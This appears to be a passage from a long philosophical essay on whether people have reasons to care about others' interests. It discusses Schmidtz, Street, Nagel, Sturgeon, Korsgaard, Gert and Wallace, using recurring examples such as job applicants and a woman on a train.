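Simply taking people's concern for others for granted is also unsatisfying, as David Schmidtz acknowledges in *Reasons for Altruism*. He asks whether a person who set aside that concern and considered only her own interests would have reason to want it back. He thinks she usually would, because self-regard is fragile and can fade in someone whose life contains little worth surviving for. Caring about other people gives her more to live for, though it also exposes her to new disappointments. The concern has to be genuine, however, since a person who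 treats her friends merely as aids to a fuller life has gained no new ends. Schmidtz compares acquiring this concern to learning to like vegetables for the sake of one's health. Health is the motive for acquiring the taste, but it need not be what one enjoys about the vegetables.

Schmidtz distinguishes this concern from respect, which he defines as accepting limits on what one does to others in pursuing one's goals. People want to deserve their successes as well as have them, and they want an honest rapport with others that a liar cannot have. One of the two job applicants may therefore feel no concern for her rival and still have reason not to hide his interview letter, because she wants to be someone who won the job fairly. Schmidtz's argument does not require the rival to offer her anything in return, unlike David Gauthier's, which derives moral constraints from mutual advantage.

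People acquire concern and respect largely through habit, so Schmidtz gives more weight to small acts, such as giving directions or pushing a car out of a snowbank, than to heroic ones. His argument gives Serena a reason to become the kind of person who would stop for Victoria. Stopping now might be a good way to begin. But if stopping would not change her, the argument gives her no reason to stop this time, however badly Victoria needs her.

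The argument also doesn't apply to everyone. A person struggling to survive may be unable to take on new concerns, and others may find enough to live for in solitary projects, or in war. Schmidtz accepts this. He thinks that philosophers who insist on reasons for everyone are likely to end up with reasons for no one, and that societies have to deal with people who have no reason to care. He also thinks that trying to care about everyone would impoverish a life, and that morality requires us to respect everyone but not to care about them all.

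### Whether Caligula is missing a reason

Moral realists, who think that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, believe that Street has left something out. On their view the victims' agony is a reason for Caligula to stop, and he fails to see it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought realism more plausible than its rivals because only a realist can say that torture is wrong always and everywhere. The blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) summarises Street's four answers:

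- Hardly any human being is likely to have values as coherent as Caligula's.
- If we imagined him in full detail, his having such reasons would seem less odd.
- His reasons are not ours, so we can still condemn him.
- We would be within our rights to stop him.

The first answer makes the problem rare but does not remove it. Street has defended something like the second for Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her argument that, if his indifference vanishes at midnight, the earlier man and the Tuesday man are effectively at war, with one arranging an agonising operation that the other will regret. His apparent blindness to a reason then looks more like a conflict between two sets of preferences. Caligula has no such conflict, and it is harder to see what further detail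 would make his case less disturbing.

The last two answers are stronger. They let Street say almost everything people want to say about Caligula, except that he has made a mistake. That omission may matter, since Bratman has suggested that ordinary thinking about reasons supports Gibbard, who denied that Caligula has any reason to torture. Hopster answers with experiments on whether people think at least one side of a moral disagreement must be wrong. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, participants who had classed the issue as moral treated first-trimester abortion as objective in only 15% of cases, but robbing a bank to pay for a holiday in 60% to 85%. Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2011 that people became more relativist as they considered individuals from less familiar cultures, and then aliens. An ideally coherent Caligula may be more like an alien than a neighbour. Still,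 torture for fun is much worse than bank robbery, and the participants were not judging what reasons such a person would have.

Street also has an evolutionary counter-argument. Natural selection shaped our capacity for moral judgement, and it favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. If moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, realists need to explain why our judgements should match those truths, when we could as easily be as blind to them as realists say Caligula is. A realist may reply that the same worry would undermine mathematics, or that we have no grounds for treating every possible morality as equally likely to be true. Neither reply explains how we came to be right about morality, though both make it less obvious that realists owe a special explanation.

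Even if the realists are right, Caligula's reason to stop may not come from recognising other people's reasons. Pain could count against torture whether or not he grasps what his victims want or why. Realism is also compatible with egoism, since it could be true, whatever anyone thinks, that each person has reason to pursue only her own good. To get from the second step to the third, a realist has to show that some reasons are agent-neutral as well as independent of our attitudes.

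Without appealing to attitude-independent values, Street has since looked for a mistake that people like Sadie make. In *On Recognizing Oneself in Others*, she compares someone who fails to treat other people as equal in value to themselves with someone who mistakes their own reflection for a stranger. According to The Bates Student, she builds on an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which a shopper follows a trail of sugar through a supermarket to find whoever is making the mess, then realises that he is making it himself. Street suggests that if "I" refers to the awareness in which thoughts and pains appear, Sadie is located in Victoria just as much as in Sadie.

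A Humean could welcome this, because Sadie already minds her own pain and would be correcting a false belief about whose pain it was. But the supermarket example involves only one shopper, and the fact that Sadie and Victoria are both aware does not show that they are the same person.

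## Nagel's argument that reasons hold for everyone

Thomas Nagel looked for a mistake in people like Sadie long before Street did. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he argued that someone who accepts that a stranger has reasons but sees in them no reason for herself has not fully grasped that she is one person among many, all equally real. If he was right, nobody can consistently take the second step without taking the third.

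Nagel uses the word "altruism" in his title in a modest sense, to mean that one person's interest directly influences what another does, simply because the interest gives the other a reason to act. His examples, which Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, include telling someone that he has a flat tyre or a wasp on his hamburger. Such acts require no sacrifice, so a person who sees no reason to perform them cannot object that they are too burdensome.

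### From other times to other people

Nagel began with prudence. A woman who will move to Lisbon next spring will then have reason to speak Portuguese. Most people would say that she therefore has a reason to start learning now, even if she doesn't feel like it. If she agrees that she will need the language but thinks this is nothing to her until spring, she seems to be treating the present as the only real time in her life. Nagel thought that people who ignore the reasons of others make a parallel mistake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

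1. A reason that I will have later gives me a reason to act now, because the present is only one time in my life among others that are equally real.
2. In the same way, I am only one person among others who are equally real.
3. If I accept this, I can think of myself impersonally, as a person of a certain description, and whatever I judge about myself in the first person I can also judge from that standpoint.
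4. When I judge that I have a reason, I accept a justification for doing or wanting something, and this can be enough to explain why I act. Nagel calls this the judgement's motivational content.
5. The same judgement must keep that content when I make it impersonally.
6. If the reason is purely agent-relative, the impersonal judgement loses the content, and only the added thought "I am that person" brings it back.
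7. Anyone who accepts purely agent-relative reasons therefore treats herself as real in a way that other people are not. Nagel calls this practical solipsism, after the view that only one's own mind exists.
8. So whenever someone has a genuine reason to pursue an end, everyone has a reason to promote it.

An example of Nagel's, quoted by Piper, makes the fifth and sixth steps easier to follow. A man is about to step on the gouty toes of someone called T. N., who has a reason to move his foot. Suppose T. N. considers the scene without using the fact that he is T. N. Nagel asks whether the judgement that T. N. has a reason to move already disposes him to want the foot out of the way, or does so only once he adds "I am T. N." If he has to add this, the gout and the descending heel justify nothing until he knows whose toes they are. If he doesn't, anyone who makes the judgement has a reason to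 want the foot safe, including the man about to tread on it.

Nagel argues that a practical solipsist decides what to do in a way that would make sense only if other people were less real than she is. She may still believe that they have minds and know exactly how much gout hurts them.

The conclusion makes the second step much harder to take. If the avenger's injury gives him a genuine reason to burn down his partner's house, the listener also has a reason to promote the fire. A listener who is sure that nobody else has any reason to want the fire must conclude that the avenger has none either. The two job applicants have good reasons, so each acquires a reason to want the other to succeed. Nagel therefore needed principles for combining the many reasons that other people's interests would supply. His argument does not make any one of these reasons an obligation.

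### What resentment is supposed to prove

Parents often ask children a version of Nagel's question: "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Christine Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, reconstructs the reasoning behind it. A man who is tormenting a stranger is asked to imagine a stranger tormenting him. He would dislike this, but he would also resent it, and his resentment would include the thought that his dislike gives the tormentor a reason to stop. Since the imagined tormentor doesn't know him, that reason cannot depend on who he is. He must therefore believe that a person's suffering gives others a reason to stop causing it just because it is a person's, and this applies to the stranger he is tormenting now.

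Nagel's argument depends largely on the difference between disliking something and resenting it. A chess player dislikes losing her queen without thinking that her opponent had a reason to spare it. A thoroughly consistent egoist could view every injury the same way. Nagel's question shows that such an egoist would have to give up resentment entirely, which few people who call themselves egoists could do, but it does not refute his position.

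For everyone else, according to a summary of Nagel's reasoning from Oxford University Press, if we think others have reasons not to harm us, "simple consistency" leads to the conclusion that we have reasons to care about them. But the man in the example may think only that each person has a reason not to torment people himself, which is narrower than a reason to care. That would not be a reason for him to rescue strangers from other tormentors.

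A more revealing question is whether the victim would resent a passer-by who could have ended the torment by ringing a bell and didn't bother. Most people would, but they would be less likely to resent a passer-by who took no interest in their hobbies. The man with the church organ might be hurt to learn that the woman opposite had known about the archive, but his complaint would be much weaker than the victim's. So resentment supports Nagel's conclusion better for pain than for goals in general, and Nagel himself later drew a similar distinction.

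### Whether to start from prudence

Nagel's parallel assumes that people should care about their own futures. Derek Parfit showed that the comparison between times and persons can also lead away from altruism. His *Reasons and Persons* (1984) criticises the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would make her own life as a whole go best. The theory is neutral about times but partial about persons, since it counts her pain next year as much as an equal pain today but gives a stranger's pain no weight in itself.

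Sidgwick had already noticed that this combination is odd, and Parfit argues that it exposes the theory to attack from two sides. A moralist can ask why it should matter whose pain it is if it doesn't matter when the pain comes. Someone who cares only about her present aims can ask why a reason should hold at all times if it need not hold for all people.

The second challenge is also awkward for Nagel. He hoped to lead prudent people to altruism, but they could become just as consistent by abandoning prudence instead. A Humean who thinks all reasons depend on present desires has already abandoned it.

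Defenders of the self-interest theory usually reply that times and persons differ in an important way. The woman who studies Portuguese tonight will herself enjoy speaking it in Lisbon, whereas someone who gives up an evening for a stranger may get nothing back. Parfit thought this reply overstates how unified a life is. On his view, a person's connections with her later self vary in strength and can be quite weak, so a sacrifice for the person one will be in forty years is more like a sacrifice for somebody else than people suppose.

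### Sturgeon's objection

Nicholas Sturgeon's paper "Altruism, Solipsism and the Objectivity of Reasons" (1974) did the most damage. William Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, sets out its main objection, which concerns the requirement that a person's judgements keep their motivational content when he makes them impersonally. Sturgeon asked why an agent-relative reason should fail to meet this requirement, and found that Nagel had to be making two assumptions:

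- A judgement motivates a person only if he recognises it as being about his own reasons, or can use it, with his other beliefs, to reach a conclusion about his own reasons.
- A person who judges impersonally must set aside all knowledge of who he is.

In Sturgeon's baseball example, a man believes that the runner on first base has reason to try to steal second, and he knows that he is that runner. His belief can motivate him even if the reason is purely agent-relative, because he can infer that he has a reason to run. To reach the result Nagel wants, the man has to ignore that he is the runner.

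But if he ignores his knowledge of who he is, he can never reach a conclusion that begins "I have reason to", and on the first assumption only such a conclusion could motivate him. No impersonal judgement could then motivate anyone, whether it was "Everyone has reason to protect T. N.'s toes" or "T. N. has reason to protect his own toes". Agent-relative reasons therefore fail Nagel's test only if people may not use their knowledge of who they are, in which case agent-neutral reasons fail it too.

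According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel rejected his argument because of Sturgeon's paper, and most philosophers regard it as a failure. Piper raises a simpler doubt about the charge of solipsism. Someone may fervently believe that somebody ought to clean up the rubbish in her neighbourhood, yet feel no inclination to do it until she realises that she is that somebody. Her judgements about what ought to happen don't move her much, but she doesn't think her neighbours are unreal. Piper also worries that the argument would prove too much. If judging that there is an agent-neutral reason always means accepting a justification for acting, it is hard to see how a person's own concerns could ever justify not helping.

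Brian Powell (2005), in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of this kind must fail. That claim is sweeping, but there is a general reason for pessimism. An egoist can fully accept that other people are as real as he is, because that is a claim about what exists. Refuting him requires a premise about reasons, and he has no cause to grant one that already makes reasons agent-neutral.

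### An attempt to revive the argument

Thomas quotes the philosopher Michael Ridge, who calls Nagel's argument ingenious and suggests that Nagel may have abandoned it too soon. Thomas agrees and offers a new version, published in *Dianoia*, Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal. Specialists have had little time to test this version.

Thomas imagines an omniscient observer who is nobody in particular and who controls what everyone does. The observer knows every fact about two people, A and B, including what it is like to be each of them and that each feels like "me" from the inside. Efficiency aside, it has no reason to make A's body serve A's interests rather than B's. Now suppose the observer jumps into A's mind and seems to learn something important: "I am A". Thomas replies that the observer already knew that A experiences being A, so it has learned nothing, and a thought that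 adds no information cannot create a reason. If B's experiences were unreal, that would be a reason to favour A's interests. Without such a fact, Thomas concludes, people who prefer their own interests are implicitly denying that others are equally real.

This version escapes Sturgeon's objection because it doesn't rely on motivational content or require anyone to forget who he is. However, a defender of agent-relative reasons can say that A has his reason because he is A, not because he discovered something. Similarly, a mother has a special reason to feed her son because she is his mother, and she keeps that reason even though the observer has always known about her. The observer lacks A's agent-relative reasons because it is not A.

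Perry's shopper also seems to be a counterexample, since he changes what he does when he realises that he is the one spilling the sugar. Thomas has a fair answer. He accepts that people need to know which body they control, because this tells them what they can do. The shopper, for example, learns that he can stop the mess by looking in his own trolley. But Thomas denies that such knowledge gives anyone a reason to favour the person whose body it is.

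Even if that is right, the argument does not reach the third step. Thomas concedes in a footnote that the observer so far has no reason to adopt the principle that decisions should promote people's interests. An observer with no reason to favour A over B may have no reason to benefit either.

### Headaches and mountains

Nagel later weakened his claim in two stages. In a postscript that Korsgaard quotes, added to the 1970 book, he wrote that his argument showed only that there are objective reasons "corresponding to all subjective ones", and that the subjective ones might keep some force of their own. On this version, a job applicant may have a special reason to want the salary because it would be hers, but her rival still has some reason to want her to get it.

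By the time of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel no longer thought that every reason has a counterpart for other people. He had worked out much of the new position in "The Limits of Objectivity", which he gave in 1979 as part of The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. There he still holds that pain gives everyone a reason. He imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why the pain of the patient groaning in the next bed gives that patient a reason to take one. But he asks how the other patient's pain could give him any reason to want that patient to have a painkiller. Nagel calls the question crazy, because the other patient's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and its awfulness gives him a reason to want it relieved.

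Nagel no longer claims to have a proof. He finds it self-evident that pain is bad whoever has it, but he admits that someone can deny this without contradiction. He thinks Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger is unreasonable but not inconsistent. Nagel argues that if pain were bad only for the person who has it, I would have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, yet there would be no reason for me to have an aspirin, which sounds very odd. He also argues that avoiding pain is not a project that expresses anyone's personal values, since people want a burn to stop hurting because the pain is bad, without having to decide to want this.

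Nagel's conclusion can be demanding. If two strangers are injured and one has a single dose of painkiller, Nagel thinks that person should give it to the other when the other's pain is much more severe.

Stuart Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examines several arguments for this view that find some expression in Nagel's work:

- Some reasons involve no reference to any agent, so they apply to all agents.
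- My pain seems bad when I reflect on it, even if I don't reflect on its relation to me.
- My present pain would seem bad to me even if I were unable to think about its relation to me.
- When I introspect, I seem to have a reason to end my pain that has nothing to do with its being mine.

Rachels thinks that egoism is wicked, but that all of these arguments fail utterly except the last, which gives some grounds for rejecting egoism. That argument fits the experience of a bad toothache, in which the sufferer thinks about the tooth and not about whose it is. But people often leave out what they can take for granted. Someone at a picnic who wants the rain to stop doesn't add "here", though she may not care whether it rains in the next county. An egoist could say that people leave "mine" out of their thoughts about pain in the same way, because nobody feels anyone else's.

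Nagel thinks ambitions are different. If he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he may have as strong a reason to practise as he has to get rid of a headache, but other people have little or no reason to care whether he succeeds. In *The View from Nowhere* he says the same about someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro.

Nagel thinks, roughly, that everybody has reason to see that people get what they want when the desire simply comes over them, as the desire for pain to stop does. When people adopt a desire, he thinks that getting what they want is valuable for them but does not give everybody a reason to bring it about. An outsider can recognise the pianist's point of view and acknowledge the reasons that arise within it, but Nagel says that "it is not possible to accept those reasons as one's own" without adopting that point of view. In 1970 he had thought that recognising a reason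 gave one a reason of one's own, but in the lecture he thinks this is true only of some reasons.

Nagel also accepts that some goals are harder to understand from outside. He doesn't think people who want to run twenty-six miles without stopping are irrational, but he finds the values behind that desire completely alien and hopes they will stay that way.

On the revised view, the woman on the train can agree that her companion has good reason to trace his organ-builder without his ambition giving her any reason to help. She has a slight reason to tell him about the archive, because it would please him and spare him some frustration. But if a good joke would please him as much, she has as much reason of this kind to tell him one. Most people would say she has more reason to mention the archive, because he is trying to find the records.

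Nagel thinks that health, food, freedom and the general means of leading a life are good in a way that anyone can appreciate, whatever their projects. Each job applicant therefore has a reason to care whether the other can pay the rent, though not whether she gets this particular job. Nagel also discusses agent-relative reasons not to maltreat people, for example by lying or breaking promises, though he is less sure that these exist. Such reasons would explain why it is wrong to hide a rival's interview letter, but they would not imply any reason to help her. They would also account for much of the resentment that his earlier argument relied on.

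The avenger's wish to burn the house is a desire he has adopted, so it gives the listener no reason to help. Nagel also does not have to count the avenger's pleasure in the fire as a reason for everyone, because his claim about pleasure covers only pleasures that do not depend on desires that themselves need justifying.

### How far one person can make things valuable

Nagel needed a way to decide which desires give everyone a reason, and Korsgaard explains his test as a question about authority. If every desire gave everyone a reason to satisfy it, a person would be legislating for the whole human race each time she wanted something. Nagel gives people this authority over their own inner states and over the conditions that determine what living their lives is like. Nobody is better placed than the person with a headache to say whether it is bad. But Nagel doesn't extend this authority to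 things entirely outside the person.

Korsgaard illustrates the limit with someone who wants his statue to stand on a university campus. He would enjoy seeing it there, and that pleasure might give other people a reason to put it up. His friends might also have special reasons to help him. Korsgaard excludes these reasons by supposing that he is nobody in particular and wants the statue to go up after his death, when he will not know about it. If his wish alone gave everyone a reason to satisfy it, he could control how the campus looks even after he died.

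The test works better for the statue than for Kilimanjaro. A climber climbs with her own body, and for a keen mountaineer climbing is a large part of what her life is like. To exclude the climb, Nagel has to rely on the fact that she adopted the ambition. But asking whether she adopted it can give a different answer from asking about authority. A man might long for a statue without ever having chosen to, and someone who works for years to acquire a taste for opera ends up with pleasures that are as much inner states as anyone's. Korsgaard doubts that most ambitions rest on bare desire, since a climber can usually tell other people what is good about climbing.

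## The Kantian view that other people's ends make claims on us

Korsgaard takes her own answer from Immanuel Kant, who gave two arguments in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) for a duty to help others. One concerns the policies a person could want everyone to follow, and the other concerns how to treat beings who can set their own goals. Neither bases the duty on the worth of the other person's goal, so the helper need not find the goal worthwhile first.

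### Kant's two arguments for helping

Kant imagines a man who is doing well and sees other people struggling. He could help them, but he thinks their troubles are no concern of his. He takes nothing from them and does not envy them. He just won't contribute anything. Kant argues, roughly as follows, that the man could not will this policy as a law for everyone:

1. The man's policy is never to help people in need.
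2. He can imagine a world in which everyone follows it, and the human race could survive there.
3. But anyone who wills an end also wills the means it requires, so far as they are in her power.
4. The man is not self-sufficient, and he may one day have ends that he can achieve only with other people's help.
5. If he willed his policy as a law, he would be willing that nobody give such help, while also willing ends that may depend on it.

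A man who refuses to help others may be charming enough to get help all his life, but he then depends on other people not adopting his policy. Kant is not predicting that people will refuse to help him.

Sidgwick objected in *The Methods of Ethics* that a strong man might weigh the risks and decide that he would gain more than he lost in a world where nobody helped anybody. The Kant scholar Barbara Herman answered this objection in "Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons" (1984). She thought Kant's argument rests on ends that nobody can give up while remaining a rational agent, rather than on a calculation about risk, whose result would depend on how fortunate a person is and how much he likes to gamble. A proud man can drop his plan to sail round the world if he finds that he needs a crew, but he cannot in the same way drop the end of staying alive and able to choose, which no human being can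 be sure of achieving unaided. Herman uses Kant's phrase "true needs" for what people must have to go on acting as rational agents.

A proud man might still say he would rather die than accept rescue. Herman has to answer that the man may not trade his own agency for his pride, a claim Humeans have no reason to accept.

Kant's second argument starts from his principle that one must treat humanity, in oneself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means the capacity to set ends. People could avoid using one another as tools simply by leaving one another alone, but Kant thought that this would satisfy only half of the principle. If a person matters as someone who sets ends, then her ends should, as far as possible, be mine too. (Kant excluded immoral ends, so he did not think that anyone had to help an avenger.)

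On Herman's reading, the argument about policies covers needs but not projects, so it doesn't cover the search by the man on the train, who has no true need to know who built his church organ. The argument from humanity does cover his search, because tracing the builder is an end he has set himself.

### How much the duty leaves open

Kant called helping others an imperfect duty. Such a duty requires a person to adopt an end, here the happiness of others, but leaves her some latitude over whom to help, when and how much. A perfect duty, such as a borrower's duty to return a book, requires a particular act for a particular person. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that nobody can fix in advance how much of her own welfare a person should give up for others, because that depends on her true needs, which she has to judge for herself. He also thought that other people decide what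 their happiness consists in, but that a helper may decline to provide things she doesn't think will make them happy, unless they have a right to them.

Interpreters disagree about how much latitude the duty to help others allows. Thomas Hill has argued that someone who really counts other people's happiness among her ends may pass up some chances to help merely because she would rather do something else. Stricter readers point to Kant's warning that an imperfect duty gives no permission to make exceptions. On their reading, a person may limit one duty only by another, as when she neglects a neighbour to look after her parents.

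Herman's account leaves very little latitude to refuse help when someone's true needs are at stake. Someone who can pull a drowning man out of a river may not refuse because she has already helped enough people this month. She may refuse only if the rescue would endanger her own true needs.

On either reading, the fourth step takes an unusual form when the goal is an ordinary project. People may blame a man who never helps anyone, but one refusal does not prove that he lacks the required end. The woman opposite the organ restorer might be tired, or absorbed in a letter, and still care about other people's ends. If she keeps quiet on every such occasion for no reason, it becomes hard to believe that she cares about them.

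### Values that people create between them

Korsgaard's "The Reasons We Can Share" turns Kant's argument from humanity into a theory of where values come from. Korsgaard thinks it is a mistake to assume that "the business of morality is to bring something about". She blames this assumption for much of Nagel's difficulty in keeping his theory from turning into utilitarianism. In her view, morality concerns how people should relate to one another, and their task is to find reasons they can share.

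Korsgaard begins with an ambiguity in the idea of a reason for everyone. A realist may think that value, like sunlight, would exist even if nobody were there to see it. One person's happiness would then give others a reason to promote it because happiness is good in itself. Korsgaard prefers a view she calls intersubjectivism, on which values exist for all rational agents but would not exist in a world without them. For example, we could say that eating chocolate is good for us because we like it so much. It would be odd to say instead that our taste buds detect a value that chocolate had all along.

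On this view, a goal is at first valuable only to the person who has it. It becomes valuable to others when their attitude towards that person leads them to share it. Someone who takes up a stranger's goal therefore helps to create a value rather than discovering one they had overlooked.

Intersubjectivism also affects whether values can be added together. If everything good is good for someone, then two people can each benefit from being happy, but there is nobody for whom their combined happiness is good. Korsgaard therefore denies that reasons can be added across persons. Her theory does not need Nagel's principles for combining reasons, because there is no total for anyone to maximise.

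### The structure of an ambition

Korsgaard's main example is an ambition to write a book on Kant's ethics that all ethics classes will require. On Nagel's later view, this gives the writer a reason to get the book onto reading lists and gives nobody else a reason to put it there. She thinks this makes the ambition sound like vanity, as if the writer wanted to write a good book only as a way of making people read it. She divides the ambition into two thoughts instead:

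- Someone should write a book on Kant good enough to be required reading.
- I want to be that someone.

Anyone can agree that someone should write the book, but the wish to be its author is the writer's alone. Korsgaard grants that this wish gets people through a lot of hard work, but denies that it is a further reason for action. If it were, the writer would have a reason to stop other Kant scholars from finishing their books. She calls that wish a perversion of ambition, and compares it to the attitude of a lover who values his darling's happiness only if he produces it.

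The two job applicants partly fit this description. Each can think that someone good should do the job and want to be that person, but this gives neither a reason to hide the other's interview letter. However, each also needs the salary. An applicant who cannot pay her rent wants more than a special relation to something good, and knowing that somebody got the money will not console her.

Mountaineers and collectors of barbed wire can pursue their ambitions without thinking that someone ought to climb the mountain or collect the wire. Korsgaard replies that they can still explain what attracts them. A climber may mention the views, the struggle with the elements or the challenge of overcoming fear. Other people could come to care about these things even if most never will, and Korsgaard hears in such explanations "the familiar voice of humanity". Some ambitions can't be explained in this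 way, such as a man's wish to have his statue on campus after his death. She suspects that even he has no reason to pursue that goal.

### Respect for the person who has the goal

Korsgaard argues that people should promote one another's ends "out of respect for the humanity of those who have them", not because they can see what is good about those ends. Climbing and stamp-collecting both express the human capacity to find things interesting. A realist who helps the climber only if he finds climbing worthwhile lets their relationship depend on his opinion of mountains. Korsgaard considers this a moral wrong as well as a theoretical mistake.

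If she is right, the four steps do not come in their usual order. The helper does not first grant that the climber has good reason to climb and then acquire a reason of her own. She has a reason to help because the climber is a person with a goal, and respect for the climber also leads her to expect that the goal makes sense. In a note, Korsgaard distinguishes four degrees of sharing someone's end:

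- agreeing to promote it because it is hers;
- trusting that there must be something interesting about it because it is hers;
- seeing what is interesting about it;
- coming to have it as one's own.

The woman on the train might tell the restorer about the archive while thinking that old organs are a silly hobby. She would have helped him, but Korsgaard would say that her patronising attitude falls short of what morality requires. Understanding why he cares about the organ would improve how she helps him, though she had a reason to help him before she understood.

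Korsgaard does not think anyone has a duty to act on everyone's reasons, because nobody can. She says that other people's reasons apply to us through "the claims of proximity", so someone nearby who needs immediate help with his ambition gives a bystander a reason to act. She adds that people have a claim on one another's help when they desperately need it or when others can readily give it. The restorer is sitting a few feet away and telling him would take a minute, so he seems to have such a claim.

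It is not obvious why nearness should matter. A restorer in another country has the same humanity, and writing to him would take only a little longer. Perhaps nearness matters only because it determines whom one can help, in which case far more people count as near now than in Kant's time. Or perhaps people who meet are already dealing with each other, and one cannot ignore the other without slighting him. That would fit Korsgaard's view that values arise from relationships, but the restorer's claim would then depend on more than his humanity.

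Korsgaard also argues against purely agent-relative reasons from the way people complain. Nagel suggested that a person's reasons not to deceive or injure others belong to her alone. Korsgaard objects that the victim would then have no grounds for complaint. If a mountaineer fails to make a climb that she has every reason to make, a stranger may think her irrational, but it is none of his business. An applicant whose rival hides her interview letter, however, does have grounds for complaint. The reason not to hide the letter must therefore be one that she and her rival share.

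Korsgaard uses Nagel's early argument about resentment to explain how two people come to share a reason of this kind. But she admits that her own argument is incomplete, because it explains what follows once I recognise someone as a person but not why I must do so.

### Whether reasons can be private

In *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures published in 1994, Korsgaard tried to fill this gap with an argument modelled on one of Ludwig Wittgenstein's. Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to communicate to anyone else. If a word simply referred to whatever sensation made its speaker feel like using it, he could never use it wrongly, so it would have no definite meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons resemble meanings in that both are binding on people, and however a person binds himself to a meaning, he must be able to bind someone else in the same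 way.

Korsgaard supports this with everyday examples. If somebody tells you to picture a yellow spot, you will probably do it before you can decide whether to cooperate, and if you picture a pink one you will have made a mistake. If somebody calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will now be ignoring them. You will probably call back that you are late for an appointment. Because you feel the need to offer a reason in return, Korsgaard infers that the caller has given you a reason to stop, and that people seem to need a reason to disregard the reasons of others.

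An egoist could reply that this shows only how easily people give in to pressure. Telephone fraudsters rely on people's reluctance to hang up, but few of us would say that a fraudster's voice gives us a good reason to stay on the line. Korsgaard anticipates this reply and returns to Nagel's question about the tormented stranger. She argues that the question could fail to reach the tormentor only if he heard it as mere noise, which is impossible for someone who knows the language. He acknowledges, by hearing the words as words, that the speaker is someone and that he is too.

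That may be so, but Street's Caligula could also acknowledge it, and enjoy his victims' pleas partly because he knows someone is there to suffer.

Korsgaard gives the example of a student who comes to a teacher's door and asks to talk. The teacher has to finish a letter and go home, and suggests three o'clock tomorrow, which suits the student. If reasons are private, each of them consults their own reasons and announces the result, and they stop when the announcements happen to coincide. Korsgaard thinks it more natural to say that they reason together and make a single decision. On her account, each person's reasons count for both of them, so they have done something closer to cooperation than the coherence described by the private account.

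Korsgaard's description seems right for many teachers and students. But two traders who dislike each other could settle on a price through a very similar exchange, and the private account seems right for them. An egoist may add that the teacher and student have a personal relationship, which gives each a special reason to consider the other. Korsgaard answers that if people ever reason together, there is no obvious reason why they couldn't usually do so when they talk. That makes shared reasoning possible between strangers, but she needs to show that strangers already have reason to engage in it.

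### Reasons that people could share

Few philosophers accept the comparison with language. In *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, Ayars (2024) lists Joshua Gert and R. Jay Wallace among the comparison's many critics. Gert (2012) explains in *Korsgaard's Private-Reasons Argument* that Korsgaard's theory at first makes reasons depend on a person's practical identity, the description under which she values herself, such as being a mother or a climber. Such reasons look agent-relative, so Korsgaard needs the comparison with language to show that they are agent-neutral.

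The usual objection is that people may be able to share a reason without already sharing it. If Wittgenstein was right, other people must be able to understand any meaning I can. By analogy, they must be able to understand any reason I have, and perhaps adopt it, but it does not follow that they already have it. An egoist can explain that each person has reason to promote only her own happiness, and his listeners will understand him without acquiring any reason to make him happy. *Social Relations and Constructivist Publicity of Reasons* gives an example of this limit, in which my reason to eat a sandwich could give you a reason to buy me one, provided that you are committed to keeping me fed.

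Molina (2023), in *Razones públicas y normatividad moral*, argues that Korsgaard's own theory cannot safely close this gap. On that theory, a consideration has authority over a person when she reflects on and endorses it. Korsgaard could therefore say that your reason binds me once I endorse it, but then it would not bind people who don't, and respect for humanity would become conditional. In *Wittgenstein, Korsgaard and the Publicity of Reasons*, Gert goes further and argues that Wittgenstein's ideas count against Korsgaard's project. Wittgenstein denied that people need anything like a mental representation of a rule to guide them in following it, whereas Korsgaard's moral agents reflect on their principles and then act on them. Korsgaard has since emphasised that she intended only an analogy.

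Gert has also questioned how much a shared reason would require of anyone. In *Brute Rationality* (2004) he distinguishes a reason's power to justify an action from its power to require it. The chance to save strangers from hunger can justify a large sacrifice without making it irrational to refuse. If Gert is right, other people's needs could give everyone a reason to help, but those who ignored that reason could still be rational.

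Wallace keeps part of Korsgaard's conclusion but rejects her argument for it. As Ayars states his version, whatever gives one person a reason to do something also gives everyone else a reason not to interfere with her doing it. Wallace points out that the stronger her reason is, the stronger theirs is. If a neighbour wants to buy a house that would suit her very well, other people have a strong reason not to interfere, but their reason is much weaker if she wants to buy a cup of coffee. Wallace thinks this follows from our best understanding of what people have reason to do, and he does not try to derive it from the nature of reasons.

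On this view, each job applicant's good reasons for wanting the job give the other a reason not to hide that applicant's letter. The woman on the train, however, doesn't interfere with anyone by keeping quiet, so the restorer's search may give her no reason to speak. *The Publicity of Reasons and the Requirement of Non-Interference* (2011) addresses this difficulty. If public reasons require only non-interference, Wallace needs another explanation of why people have reasons to give aid.

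Wallace's claim is also hard to test with examples. Ayars considers someone who has some reason to rob a bank. If onlookers have a reason not to stop the robbery, it is too weak for anybody to dwell on, which makes it hard to tell apart from no reason at all. The chess player may be a clearer counterexample, because she sees that her opponent has excellent reason to attack on the king's side, yet she does not seem to have any reason to let him. A defender of Wallace could reply that the players have agreed to obstruct each other. But job applicants and rival shopkeepers have made no such agreement, and they too seem free to compete.

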